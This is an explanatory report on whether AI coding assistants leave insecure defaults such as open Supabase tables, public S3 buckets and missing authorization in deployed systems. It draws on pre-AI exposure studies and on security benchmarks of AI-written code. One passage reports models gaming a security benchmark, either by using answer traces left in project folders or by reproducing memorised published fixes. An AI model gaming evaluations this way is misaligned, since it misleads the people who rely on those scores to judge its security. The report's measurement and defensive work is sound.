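# Do AI coding assistants introduce insecure defaults into deployed systems?

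## What counts as an insecure default, and where an assistant can introduce one

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write software for a person. Early assistants completed single lines of code. Current ones write whole applications and configure the cloud services that run them. These applications often hold data about other people, and a few access rules and settings determine whether strangers can read it. An assistant can write those rules badly or leave them out. Whether assistants introduce insecure defaults into deployed systems therefore depends on how often they make such errors, how many of these reach the public internet, and how many people would have made the same errors without an assistant.

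Access control has two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually with a password or a code sent to a phone. Authorization then decides what that person may do. Microsoft describes the same sequence, in which the system identifies the user by credentials and its policies then grant specific permissions. An application can authenticate users correctly but fail to authorize their requests. For example, a shop might require a login but then show invoice 1234 to any customer who types that number into the address bar. Broken access control is the usual name for this failure to check whether a user may read or change a particular thing.

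A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, such as a storage folder open to the public or a debugging mode left on by mistake. The software itself may contain no bug. Many of these settings are now in infrastructure as code, which means files (Terraform is a common format) that declare which cloud resources should exist and how to set them up. An assistant can write these files as easily as it can write a web page.

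MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains several public catalogues of software flaws, lists insecure defaults under *CWE-1188*. The entry covers products that start up with an unsafe setting which the maker expects the installer or administrator to change. According to MITRE, developers make products as open and easy to use as they can, assuming that somebody will tighten the settings later. That definition covers defaults in a product, but AI-written software needs a slightly wider one, because whatever an assistant produces when nobody mentions security is also a default in practice. In this wider sense, an insecure default is a setting or omission that leaves a system open unless someone acts to close it.

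Researchers sort their findings with three public lists. The first, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), assigns numbers to types of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that can, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The second, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), assigns numbers to publicly known flaws in specific products, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. A sports club's own website is hardly a product in that sense, so a count of CVE records will miss most misconfigured applications. The third list is the Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit devoted to software security. OWASP describes it as an awareness document that reflects broad agreement on the most critical risks to web applications, and has revised it periodically since 2003. The 2025 edition ranks broken access control first and security misconfiguration second,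 according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*.

MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A02:2025* places sixteen entries under misconfiguration, including passwords in configuration files and active debugging code, but not CWE-1188. MITRE puts "Incorrect Default Permissions", a closely related weakness, under broken access control. Two studies can therefore count the same open table under different categories, which makes their category totals hard to compare.

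An exposure is data that a stranger could read, and it becomes a breach when a stranger reads it. Researchers can often confirm an exposure from outside with a single request to a live site. Confirming a breach requires access logs or finding the stolen data elsewhere, and many small applications keep no useful logs. Exposure counts therefore don't measure the number of victims, and the absence of known breaches is only weak evidence that no one read the data.

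### Three kinds of assistant

How much of the code a person reads before it goes live depends partly on the tool. Code completion suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion, so she sees every line, though she may not think about it. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, takes a task in ordinary language, reads the project, edits as many files as it needs and runs commands by itself. It produces a record of its changes, called a diff, which the programmer can study, skim or approve unread. An app builder, such as Lovable, turns a description into a hosted application with a database. Many users of app builders cannot read code, and they judge the result by clicking through it.

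Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI while reading little or none of the code. It is a way of working that isn't tied to any one product. An experienced engineer can vibe-code with an agent, and a careful user of an app builder can ask somebody to audit the code. The harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and checks, also matters. The same model might write an access rule in a harness whose instructions call for one and omit it in another.

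Supabase (2026), a company that hosts databases, said it changed its own settings partly because people review database changes less than they used to. In its early days, it wrote, a person reviewed each change to a database's structure and turned on protection while doing so. Now, it said, agents, scripts and AI platforms also create tables, often without anyone reading the diff. Supabase gave no figures, and it was explaining a decision that would inconvenience some customers, but it is well placed to see how its customers create tables.

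### An open profiles table

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks an assistant to build a members' website where each member has a profile with a name, phone number and home address. The assistant writes a few lines of SQL, a database language, to create a table called `profiles` with one row per member. A `user_id` column records whose row it is. The database runs on Supabase, which uses the open-source database PostgreSQL.

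In an older style of web application, the browser talks to a server, and code on the server decides what to fetch from the database and return. Supabase instead generates a web interface to the database, called the Data API, so a page in the browser can query tables directly. To do this, the page carries a key that identifies the application, while the user signs in separately. The key is public by design, since anyone who loads the page can find it in the source. Supabase's *API keys* compares it to a key that is taped to a building's front door and opens only the lobby.

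Two checks inside the database determine what a visitor can do with its data. Grants determine whether a class of visitor may perform an operation on a table at all, and row-level security policies then determine which rows the operation can touch. On projects with Supabase's older settings, which the company began to replace in 2026, a new table starts with grants that let even signed-out visitors read, add, change and delete rows, as Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains. Row-level security is off until someone enables it. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a table has no policies by default, and anyone with access to the table has equal access to every row.

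A stranger can open the club's page, copy the key and the database's address from the browser's developer tools, and request the whole `profiles` table. The database returns every member's phone number and home address. The stranger needs no password and exploits no bug, because every component works as documented. With the older grants, the stranger could also change or delete the table's contents.

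Two statements limit reading to each member's own row:

```sql
alter table profiles enable row level security;

create policy "own row only"
  on profiles for select
  to authenticated
  using ( auth.uid() = user_id );
```

The first statement turns on the row check, after which the database denies everything that no policy allows. The second lets signed-in users read (`select`) rows whose `user_id` matches `auth.uid()`, the ID of the user making the request. Supabase suggests thinking of a policy as an extra `WHERE` clause on every query, so a request for all profiles returns only those whose `user_id` is the caller's own, whatever the browser asked for. Adding, changing and deleting rows require separate policies. The policy for changes should check the row both before and after the edit, because otherwise a user could reassign a row to somebody else.

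When the treasurer signs in and opens his profile, he sees only his own name and address. With row-level security off, this is because the assistant wrote a filter into the page's code that requests only his row. He would see the same screen with the policy in place, because the database would return only the row he is allowed to read. The filter doesn't protect the data, since a stranger can send a request without it, but nobody who tests the site by using it will ever send that request.

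The opposite mistake is easy to notice. If the assistant turns on row-level security but writes no policy, the profile page comes up empty and the treasurer complains within a minute. Ordinary testing therefore catches access rules that are too strict but misses those that are too loose. An assistant that keeps adjusting the code until the page works gets the same one-sided feedback. It can quickly fix the empty page by adding a policy whose condition is `true`. If that policy covers signed-out visitors, the table is public again. If it covers only signed-in users, the app has authentication without authorization, as in the invoice shop example, and every member can read every other member's address.

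The difference shows up only when someone makes a request as another user or without signing in. Supabase advises developers to write such tests for each table, covering what signed-in and signed-out visitors can and cannot do. When a policy filters out a row, the database returns nothing and raises no error, so a test that checks only for error messages can pass while revealing little about whether the policy works.

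A sensible policy can also fail to protect the data. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, bypasses row-level security by default, so a view over `profiles` exposes the rows that the policy on `profiles` withholds. A policy may rely on a part of the user's record that the user can edit. The assistant may also put the project's secret key, which bypasses every policy in the database, into the page instead of the public key. A static scanner, a program that looks for known insecure patterns in code without running it, can easily find a table with no row-level security. Checking whether an existing rule is the one the club needed is harder, because the code doesn't specify who should see what.

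### Where the fault can lie

The platform, the assistant and the treasurer may all share the blame for the club's open table, because any one of them could have prevented the exposure. The platform's older settings gave strangers access to each new table. The assistant wrote the table and left out the rule. The treasurer published the site without checking it, perhaps after dismissing a warning, since Supabase's Security Advisor looks for common problems of this sort.

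How much the platform contributes to an insecure default can depend on how a table was created. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, row-level security is on by default for tables made in the web dashboard, but someone has to enable it for tables made with SQL or another tool. A beginner who switches from the dashboard to an assistant that writes SQL therefore gets less secure tables unless the assistant enables row-level security, even if the SQL is no worse than what a professional would have written.

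Companies and researchers also disagree in public about who is at fault. A platform may say that its customers are responsible for their own access rules, while a researcher says that the platform left those customers exposed. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a "disputed" label on a CVE record means that one party denies the issue is a vulnerability, and the programme does not rule on who is correct.

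### Counting exposed systems

The number of exposed systems is the product of three quantities:

**exposed systems = systems built × chance the flaw is written × chance it survives to release**

The last of these is the conditional probability that a flaw, once written, gets past every review, scan and warning before publication. Assistants can affect all three, in different directions. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

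| Invented case | Systems built | Chance flaw is written | Chance it survives | Exposed systems | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 125 | 12.5% |
| Assistants write it, same review | 3,000 | 0.125 | 0.5 | about 188 | 6.25% |
| Assistants write it, no review | 3,000 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 375 | 12.5% |

In the second case, the assistant makes the error half as often as people do, but three times as many systems exist, so the number of exposed systems rises by half. Frequent news about exposed AI-built applications is therefore compatible with assistants being safer than people per system. In the third case, nobody reviews anything, and the assistant's advantage in writing code is lost before release. A laboratory test of generated code measures only the middle factor, so it cannot distinguish the second case from the third.

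Even the middle factor is hard to measure. One common score, the secure-pass rate, is the share of generated programs that both work and pass every security test. Programs that fail to run also lower this rate, so subtracting it from one does not give the chance of a security flaw. Vulnerability density is the number of scanner findings per declared resource or line of code, so a long program can have a lower density than a short one and still contain more vulnerabilities. Larger applications also have more places for a flaw to occur. If an application has ten tables and each has a 5% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, provided the errors are independent. If an assistant repeats one habit throughout a project, the errors are not independent and the true figure is closer to 5%.

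Showing that an assistant introduced an insecure default also requires a comparison with the same system built without the assistant. Finding an AI-built application open to the internet shows that the flaw exists, but not what the treasurer would have done otherwise. He might have written the SQL himself and forgotten the same line, copied the SQL from a tutorial that omitted it, used the dashboard and been safe, or given up and kept the membership list offline.

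That last possibility raises two separate questions: how an assistant changes the risk of each system, and how it changes the total number of exposures. In the second invented case, suppose that 1,000 of the 3,000 systems would have been built anyway. People would have left 125 of those exposed and the assistant leaves about 62, so it prevents about 63 exposures. The other 2,000 systems exist only because the assistant made them easy to build, and they add 125 exposures. The assistant therefore lowers the risk of each system but raises the total by about 62. To test the effect per system, a study needs people and assistants working to the same specification on the same platform, with the same review before release. To test the effect on the total, it also needs an estimate of how many systems nobody would have built by hand.

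## Open cloud storage and databases before AI assistants

People left files and databases open to the internet for years before AI could write code for them, and that record is the baseline for judging AI assistants. Researchers have most closely studied Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service), in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out storage in containers called buckets. A bucket can hold anything from a website's logo to a company's database backups. Each bucket has a unique name that forms part of a web address, so anyone who knows or guesses the name can send a request, and the owner's access rules determine what the bucket returns.

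### How a bucket became public

S3 buckets have always been private by default (AWS, 2022), unlike the sports club's `profiles` table, which was open until someone closed it. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to open a bucket. An access control list (ACL) belongs to a single bucket or file and sets out who may read or write it. A bucket policy is a separate document that can use wildcards, so one line can open a whole folder. An owner who used such a line to publish images also published any backup that a colleague later saved in the same folder.

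An ACL can grant access to two very broad groups. "AllUsers" means everyone on the internet. "AuthenticatedUsers" means anyone signed in to any AWS account, though the name suggests the owner's staff or customers. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* notes that a free account is enough. The misleading name caused some large exposures, but it was probably not the main cause of exposure. Continella and colleagues could read the ACLs of 13,046 buckets, and only 1,647 of them granted anything to this group. The researchers suspect that the number was low because Amazon's web console did not readily offer the group. By comparison, 3,415 buckets let anonymous users rewrite the ACL itself.

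Having many settings may also have led to mistakes. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) found worse permissions on Amazon than on Google's cloud, and attributes this to Amazon having more than 100 separate permissions while Google had 14. A third provider, Alibaba, fits this explanation less well. It offered only three choices, yet strangers could write to 70 of the 123 public buckets whose permissions the team could read, though this is a small sample.

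Owners had little reason to notice that a bucket was open because, as with the club's open table, the site worked normally. No public directory lists bucket names, so an owner could easily assume that no one would find an obscure one. Warnings were also easy to dismiss because public access is often correct. In a warning to customers quoted by the Australian security team AUSCERT (2018), Amazon acknowledged that public websites and downloads are good reasons to open a bucket.

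Cable and colleagues found 4,769 public buckets in which strangers had left files, many of them warnings that anyone could write there. In 46% of cases the owner went on uploading, sometimes for years. The researchers conclude that these owners had not noticed. But an automatic backup would also keep uploading, and some owners may have read the warning and ignored it.

### What the scans found

Buckets are not listed in any directory, so researchers have to find them. In 2018, Continella and colleagues assembled about 8.8 million candidate names. They generated most of them from short letter combinations and altered dictionary words, and took the rest from links on popular websites and from records of internet addresses that other computers had looked up. Amazon's reply to each name showed whether the bucket existed and whether a stranger could list its files. The team tested whether files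 were readable by requesting the headers, but not the contents, of up to 30 files per bucket. They tested whether a bucket was writable by trying to upload a short text file explaining the problem.

Guessing in this way mostly finds buckets with short names. When Cable and colleagues rebuilt the name generator, over 99% of its successful guesses were three or four characters long, while 98% of the buckets in internet traffic records had longer names. Their system, Stratosphere, used methods from password cracking. It learned from known bucket names how people combine words, numbers and endings such as "test" or "static", and generated new names on the same patterns. Vulnerable public buckets were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names, so the earlier method had missed many of the vulnerable ones.

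| | Continella and colleagues | Cable and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Amazon | Amazon, Google, Alibaba |
| Buckets found | 240,461 | about 2.1 million |
| Anyone could list the files | 34,145 (14.2%) | about 173,000 (8%) |
| Anyone could write files | 6,599 (2.7% of all buckets found) | 3,429 (13.4% of public Amazon buckets with a readable ACL) |
| Signs of sensitive data | database dumps in 249 buckets | sensitive file names in 10.6% of public buckets |

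Both papers contain inconsistent figures. Continella and colleagues give the listable share as 11.01% in their introduction but 14.2% in their results. Cable and colleagues give 13% alongside their count of 173,000 public buckets, but 173,000 is about 8% of 2.1 million.

Many of the listable buckets served public websites or shared data sets, so none of the listable shares is an error rate. Multiplying the 173,000 public buckets by the 10.6% with sensitive file names gives a closer estimate of about 18,000 buckets, or just under 1% of all those found. This is still rough because the researchers judged files by their names without opening them. They may have counted database dumps that contained only test data and missed passports with ordinary file names. From the file names, they also identified ten especially serious cases, including a travel agency with more than 8,000 exposed travel documents.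 They reported all ten and received six responses, but five of the buckets were still public when they wrote the paper.

That 1% is a poor benchmark for AI-built applications. It is a share of all the buckets the team found, many of which held nothing private, whereas an application with user accounts nearly always stores personal data. S3 also accounted for only 7% of the 1.5 billion exposed files that ReliaQuest's *When Sharing Is Not Caring* counted across several kinds of storage and file-sharing services.

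### Where the errors came from

The best-known exposed bucket belonged to Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the US Republican Party. On 12 June 2017 Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found that anyone could open the bucket, `dra-dw`, without a password. According to UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017), it exposed 1.1 terabytes of data, including the names, home addresses and predicted political views of 198 million American voters. Access restrictions protected another 24 terabytes in the same bucket. The firm secured the exposed data on 14 June.

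UpGuard did not know how long the data had been open. Deep Root said it had last updated its security settings on 1 June, according to MPR News' *Firm contracted by RNC left millions of voter files unsecured online* (2017). This suggests that somebody changed the settings afterwards, in which case the data had been open for less than two weeks when Vickery found it. Deep Root said it knew of nobody else who had accessed the data.

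MongoDB, a widely used open-source database, had a default that was itself dangerous. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a large scan of MongoDB and similar databases, notes that most of them offer access control but by default let anyone in without a password. In 2015 John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, found about 30,000 open MongoDB databases holding some 600 terabytes. He blamed a three-year-old error in the default configuration, according to Softpedia's *Old Configuration Error Leaves 30,000 MongoDB Databases Exposed*. In Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid*, he listed `hackedDB` among the most common database names, used by 319 databases, but he could not tell whether intruders had chosen the name.

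Many MongoDB databases were still open to the internet after two years of public warnings when extortionists began wiping them on New Year's Day 2017 and leaving ransom notes. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) reported that the number of victims rose from 200 to 27,000 by 9 January. Rival gangs were overwriting each other's notes, and almost nobody who paid recovered any data, according to Krebs on Security's *Extortionists Wipe Thousands of Databases, Victims Who Pay Up Get Stiffed* (2017). In a January scan for *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017), the security company Rapid7 found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them already held to ransom.

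Microsoft Power Apps had an open default that was harder to see. Power Apps lets people build websites and forms with little code, so its customers resembled today's users of app builders. Its portals stored data in tables and displayed it through "lists", which developers could also publish through a web interface for other programs. Table permissions blocked anonymous visitors by default, but lists ignored those permissions unless the developer turned on a second setting. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) found over a thousand publicly accessible lists across a few hundred portals. UpGuard notified 47 organisations of exposures totalling 38 million records, including COVID-19 vaccination appointments and job applicants' social security numbers.

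Several government bodies told UpGuard that security reviews of their applications had missed the error. Microsoft had made the same mistake in its own portals, one of which exposed 332,000 records from its global payroll service. When UpGuard reported the problem in June 2021, Microsoft closed the case within days, saying that the product worked "by design". Microsoft had warned developers about the setting in its documentation, but that summer it changed the default so that new portals enforce table permissions on lists.

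Microsoft told Healthcare IT News that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way and that its main design tool already had strong privacy defaults, as Jercich reported in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*. As with Supabase's dashboard, a portal's safety depended partly on how it was built. Exposures continued despite the safer default. In later tests of Power Pages, the successor to these portals, a researcher found several million sensitive records open to the public, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Power Pages Data Exposure Reviewed*.

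### Capital One did not have a public bucket

In 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, stole data on more than 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The data was in S3, and Thompson reached it through a firewall on one of the bank's servers. Accounts of open buckets often include this theft, but Rich (2019), in *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach*, stressed on the day the case became public that the bucket was not open.

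Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains how the breach worked. Servers on AWS can request temporary credentials from an internal "metadata service" and use them to access other parts of the owner's account. Outsiders cannot normally reach this service. But the bank had misconfigured its firewall, so Thompson could send it a request that it forwarded to the metadata service, and the reply contained the firewall's credentials. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. The credentials belonged to a role, a set of permissions that a machine can use. This role could list the bank's buckets and read the files in them, although a firewall has little need to read credit card applications.

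FBI agent Joel Martini's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes three commands that obtained the credentials, listed more than 700 buckets or folders, and copied the data that the role could read. The bank's logs recorded copying on 22 March 2019. Capital One learned of it on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data appeared to be on GitHub. Thompson had also built a tool to search AWS accounts for misconfigurations and taken data from more than 30 organisations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Capital One paid an $80 million fine and settled customer lawsuits for $190 million.

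A scan for public buckets would have missed this weakness, and a rule against public access would not have stopped the theft, because the requests used valid credentials. Excessive permissions are therefore a separate kind of error, which a study of AI-written configuration will overlook if it counts only public buckets.

Amazon and its critics disagreed about who was to blame for the theft. Duo's *AWS Promises to Scan for Misconfigured Servers* reported that AWS's head of information security, in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, attributed it to the bank's firewall error, made worse by permissions "likely broader than intended". Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon shared responsibility because it had failed to secure its services against such forged requests, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office. A Cloudflare security manager told Krebs on Security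 that Amazon could have required extra identifying information in requests to the metadata service, as Google already did, but conceded that the change might break existing customers' software.

### From warnings to a closed default

Amazon first tried to alert owners to their public buckets. It emailed them in July 2017, and by 2018 its console labelled such buckets "Public" and customers could check their bucket permissions for free. In October 2020, Cable and colleagues created 35 deliberately open buckets on AWS. Strangers sent requests to the buckets within a day, but Amazon took four months to send a warning.

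In 2018 Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that stops an owner from accidentally making a bucket public through an ACL or a policy. From then on, the console turned it on for new buckets. Buckets created in other ways, such as with commands, programs or CloudFormation (Amazon's format for infrastructure as code), did not get it automatically until April 2023, when Amazon extended the default to every new bucket. Amazon also turned off ACLs by default on these buckets. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) specified that existing buckets would not change. The rollout began on 5 April and had reached every region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023). Supabase began a comparable change in 2026.

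Since then, anyone who wants a public S3 bucket has had to turn off the block as well as grant access. This matters for comparisons with AI because assistants usually create buckets through code rather than in the console. People made many errors in scripts and configuration files, and until 2023 one careless line in either could make a new bucket public. If an assistant writes the same line today, the result is a private bucket or an error message. If assistants now create fewer public buckets than people did in 2018, Amazon's default may explain much of the difference.

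No published measurement appears to isolate the effect of that default. Cable and colleagues provide the longest trend. They grouped the public buckets they found by date and looked for dangerous permissions, such as letting strangers write files. The share of public Amazon buckets with such permissions dipped in 2017–2018, around the time Amazon launched a tool for detecting exposed sensitive data and published several articles on S3 security. It then rose again through 2020, even though Amazon had introduced further protections in late 2018. Buckets last updated within the previous year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those last updated ten years earlier. Part of that gap may exist because owners had had a decade to fix or delete the older buckets. The data end more than two years before the 2023 change.

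The newest large study, *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025), began its counts after the change. It used an index of open buckets compiled by GrayhatWarfare, a search service. The index listed 375,451 open Amazon buckets in July 2023, 315,941 in September, 311,960 in November and 316,180 in January 2024. The researchers saw no clear pattern in these counts. Owners close buckets and create new ones, and GrayhatWarfare removes entries on request, so the totals depend partly on how it runs the index. Some files in a sample of the Amazon buckets dated from 2008, and a default that applies only to new buckets does not affect those old ones.

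Amazon probably has the records for a better test of whether blocking public access by default works. Buckets created in the console have had the block by default since 2018, but those created through code have had it only since April 2023. If the default works, the share of new buckets that are public should have fallen in 2023 among those created through code and changed little among those created in the console. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because a scan does not show how someone created a bucket.

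### What is still open

El Yadmani and colleagues published in 2025, but their bucket data stop in January 2024, so they do not measure how many buckets are open now. Some developers were already using assistants by then, so the data are not a purely human baseline. Many open buckets are harmless, and the most common files in them are pictures. The researchers therefore looked for working passwords and keys to other services, which owners are unlikely to publish on purpose. They searched ten types of file that often contain such secrets and counted only those they could confirm as valid without intruding.

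The team found 215 leaks, which it treats as a minimum. Some could have compromised an entire organisation. The team reported 160 to owners it could identify and the rest to the storage providers. Later monitoring showed that 95 leaks had ended, though only 20 organisations wrote back to acknowledge the problem. Some owners closed the bucket but did not cancel the exposed key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

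## Benchmark tests of AI-written web applications

Scans of open buckets count mistakes that have already reached the internet. Researchers studying AI assistants have instead mostly measured how often the assistants write flawed code. They give a model a programming task under controlled conditions and examine the code it produces.

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested the security of code written by GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each of which a careless completion would make vulnerable, and had Copilot finish them many times. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs had a security flaw. Later papers, including *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), still cite that figure. It is a poor estimate of how often Copilot wrote insecure code in ordinary work, because the team chose tasks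 that invite mistakes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares benchmarks, reports that the team did not check whether the programs worked. A model could therefore have earned a perfect score with code that did nothing. The same paper reports that the completions were short, about 20 lines on average.

### Attacking the finished program

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. Each of its 28 scenarios is a small service, such as a shopping cart or a newsletter's unsubscribe function. The model receives a prose description of the service and a list of its endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) with their inputs and outputs. It has to build every scenario in 14 web frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks.

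The benchmark starts each program in an isolated container. It runs functional tests to check that the program works, then runs scripted attacks against it. Both use the program's endpoints, so the same scripts work on a Python program and a Rust one. For some flaws, the scripts also inspect the program's files, database or memory use.

Each attack carries the CWE number of the flaw that it proves. CWE-863, incorrect authorization, strictly means that a program checks whether a user may do something but gets the check wrong. Benchmarks also use it for programs with no check at all. An attack of this type on the sports club's website might look like this (the example is invented and simplified):

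```python
marker = random_string()
alice, bob = sign_up("alice"), sign_up("bob")

profile = alice.post("/profiles", {"phone": marker})
assert marker in alice.get(f"/profiles/{profile.id}")

stolen = bob.get(f"/profiles/{profile.id}")
flaw_found = marker in stolen
```

The script creates accounts for Alice and Bob and saves a profile for Alice with a random string as her phone number. It then confirms that Alice can read her own profile, since otherwise a broken program would look like a secure one. Next, it signs in as Bob and requests Alice's profile. If the response contains the random string, the program certainly has the flaw, because Bob had no other way to obtain the string.

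If the string does not come back, the test proves only that this one request failed. Bob might still be able to edit Alice's profile or download a list of all members, and a signed-out visitor might be able to do both. A score based on such attacks is therefore an upper limit on how secure the programs are.

A benchmark can greatly overstate how many programs are secure, because its attacks miss some vulnerabilities. For *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write a new set of attacks for the BaxBench scenarios. Their system kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. Of the programs written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60% worked and withstood the original attacks, but only 44% worked and withstood the new ones. In a file-search scenario, the new attacks could run commands on the server,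 which the human experts had not tested for. One of the researchers audited all 71 new attacks and found only one that was unsound, so false alarms explain little of the drop. The new attacks also missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they never checked the database for passwords stored as plain text.

### Authorization compared with injection

Vero and colleagues found in early 2025 that their attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The best model had a secure-pass rate of about 35%. These totals combine different kinds of flaws, most of which are not insecure defaults in this report's sense. In an injection attack, for example, a stranger types database commands into a form field and the program runs them. Unlike exploiting the club's open table, this requires skill and a bug in the program.

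Von Arx and colleagues give separate results for each flaw. They also used their system to create AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working programs for these scenarios 83% of the time and secure ones 36% of the time. The table below shows four scenarios, the last from the original BaxBench. Each figure is the share of working programs, across all models tested, that withstood the new attacks for that flaw.

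| Scenario | Working programs | Authorization (CWE-863) | Credentials (CWE-522) | SQL injection (CWE-89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing web redirects | 60 | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Quiz workshop | 96 | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Task board with export | 65 | 3% | 97% | 94% |
| Uptime monitor | 147 | 35% | 20% | not tested |

Models have largely learned to avoid SQL injection, a well-known flaw with a standard fix that works in every program. Authorization has no standard fix, because the correct rule depends on what the application is for. Nearly every program got the rule right in two of these scenarios but wrong in the task board. The same models wrote all of the programs, so the task evidently mattered more than the choice of model. A single average for "access control" would hide most of this variation. Cross-site scripting, in which a stranger plants a script in a page that other people open,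 varied just as widely.

The credential figures are probably too high, because the new attacks do not check for plain-text passwords. The authorization figures may also overstate the models' security, because the prompts are more detailed than the club's treasurer would write. The treasurer would ask only for "a members' website", while a formal specification often states which endpoints require a login, as the one for BaxBench's login scenario does.

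In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026), of the research group Amplifying, asked two coding agents to build a web application with logins, file uploads, search and an administrator's area. The prompts named these features but did not specify security defaults. Each agent built the application six times, three times in each of two projects. The researchers then ran 33 attacks, including attempts by an ordinary user to reach the administrator's functions. They reported that on the 25 main tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the requirements and Codex with GPT-5.4 met 83.3%.

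Those scores can't be compared directly with a secure-pass rate of 36%, because they measure the share of requirements met. An application that meets 85% of 25 requirements fails about four of them, and BaxBench would count it as insecure. The framework affected the scores much more than the agent did. Applications built on FastAPI, a Python framework, met 92–96% of the requirements, and those built on Next.js, a JavaScript framework, met 73–75%. Twelve applications are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap of about 20 points suggests that much of the security that seems to come from an assistant comes from the software it builds on.

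None of these tests covers the club's mistake. The tested programs put a server between the visitor and the database, and the attacks go through that server. On Supabase, a stranger can query the table directly, and the result depends on grants and row-level security that no backend benchmark sets up. The benchmarks also leave out the cloud settings in generated Terraform.

### Adding a feature to an existing project

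Most professional programming changes existing software. Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks, from the histories of open-source Python projects in which a developer had added a feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. For each task, they removed the feature from the flawed version and asked a coding agent to write it from a plain-language description that did not mention security. The project's own tests showed whether the new code worked. The tests that came with the fix, which the researchers checked and sometimes revised, showed whether the new code had the same flaw.

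These tasks are much larger than BaxBench's. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 175 of them. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of tasks and code that was also secure in 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had the flaw. Telling the agents which type of flaw to avoid improved security, but they then broke the feature more often, so this helped little overall.

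SusVibes cannot show whether agents write less secure code than people do overall. Every task is one in which a human developer made a security mistake, so the human failure rate is 100% by construction. Similar features that developers wrote safely are not included because they left no repair for the researchers to find. An agent that avoids a fifth of these mistakes has done better than those developers did on the same tasks, but the benchmark does not measure how often agents make mistakes where people made none.

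Chen and colleagues traced 105 security flaws to the exact changes that introduced them, then gave AI agents the request the original developer had worked on, at the same point in the project's history. They also ran a static scanner to catch flaws that the original developer had not made. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks. All the tasks involve memory errors in C and C++, so the benchmark does not test access control.

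### Whether newer models do better

The best results on SusVibes and SecureVibeBench came from models released in 2025. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, publishes a leaderboard with the same two kinds of score for newer agents. *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, April 2026) reported a secure score of 22.9% for Opus 4.7 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 7.8% in the same editor. A later version of the leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, ranks GPT-5.5 in Cursor first, with 24.0%.

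Some of these gains were not real. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, examined several new models' scores and found two kinds of cheating. In some cases the model used traces of the answer left in the project folder, and in others it reproduced the project's published fix, apparently from its training data. After correcting the scores, Compagna concluded that security was still far behind functionality. The corrections and reruns also make small differences between scores less meaningful. Codex with GPT-5.4, for example, scored 17.3% in Haynes's article and 21.8% on the leaderboard.

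Endor Labs no longer counts tasks that models may have memorized toward its scores, but still uses them to detect recall. Under those rules, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranks first for both working and secure code, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*. Newer models therefore seem to write more code that both works and is secure. These overall scores don't measure whether the models have become better at access rules.

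A rising secure-pass rate can even leave the quality of the security almost unchanged, because the rate is a product:

**secure-pass rate = share of programs that work × share of working programs that survive every attack**

Von Arx and colleagues tested the BaxBench scenarios with their own stricter attacks, and their scores make it possible to separate the two. The middle column below is the secure-pass rate divided by the share of applications that work.

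| Model | Programs that work | Working programs that survive | Secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 39% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 54% | 44% |
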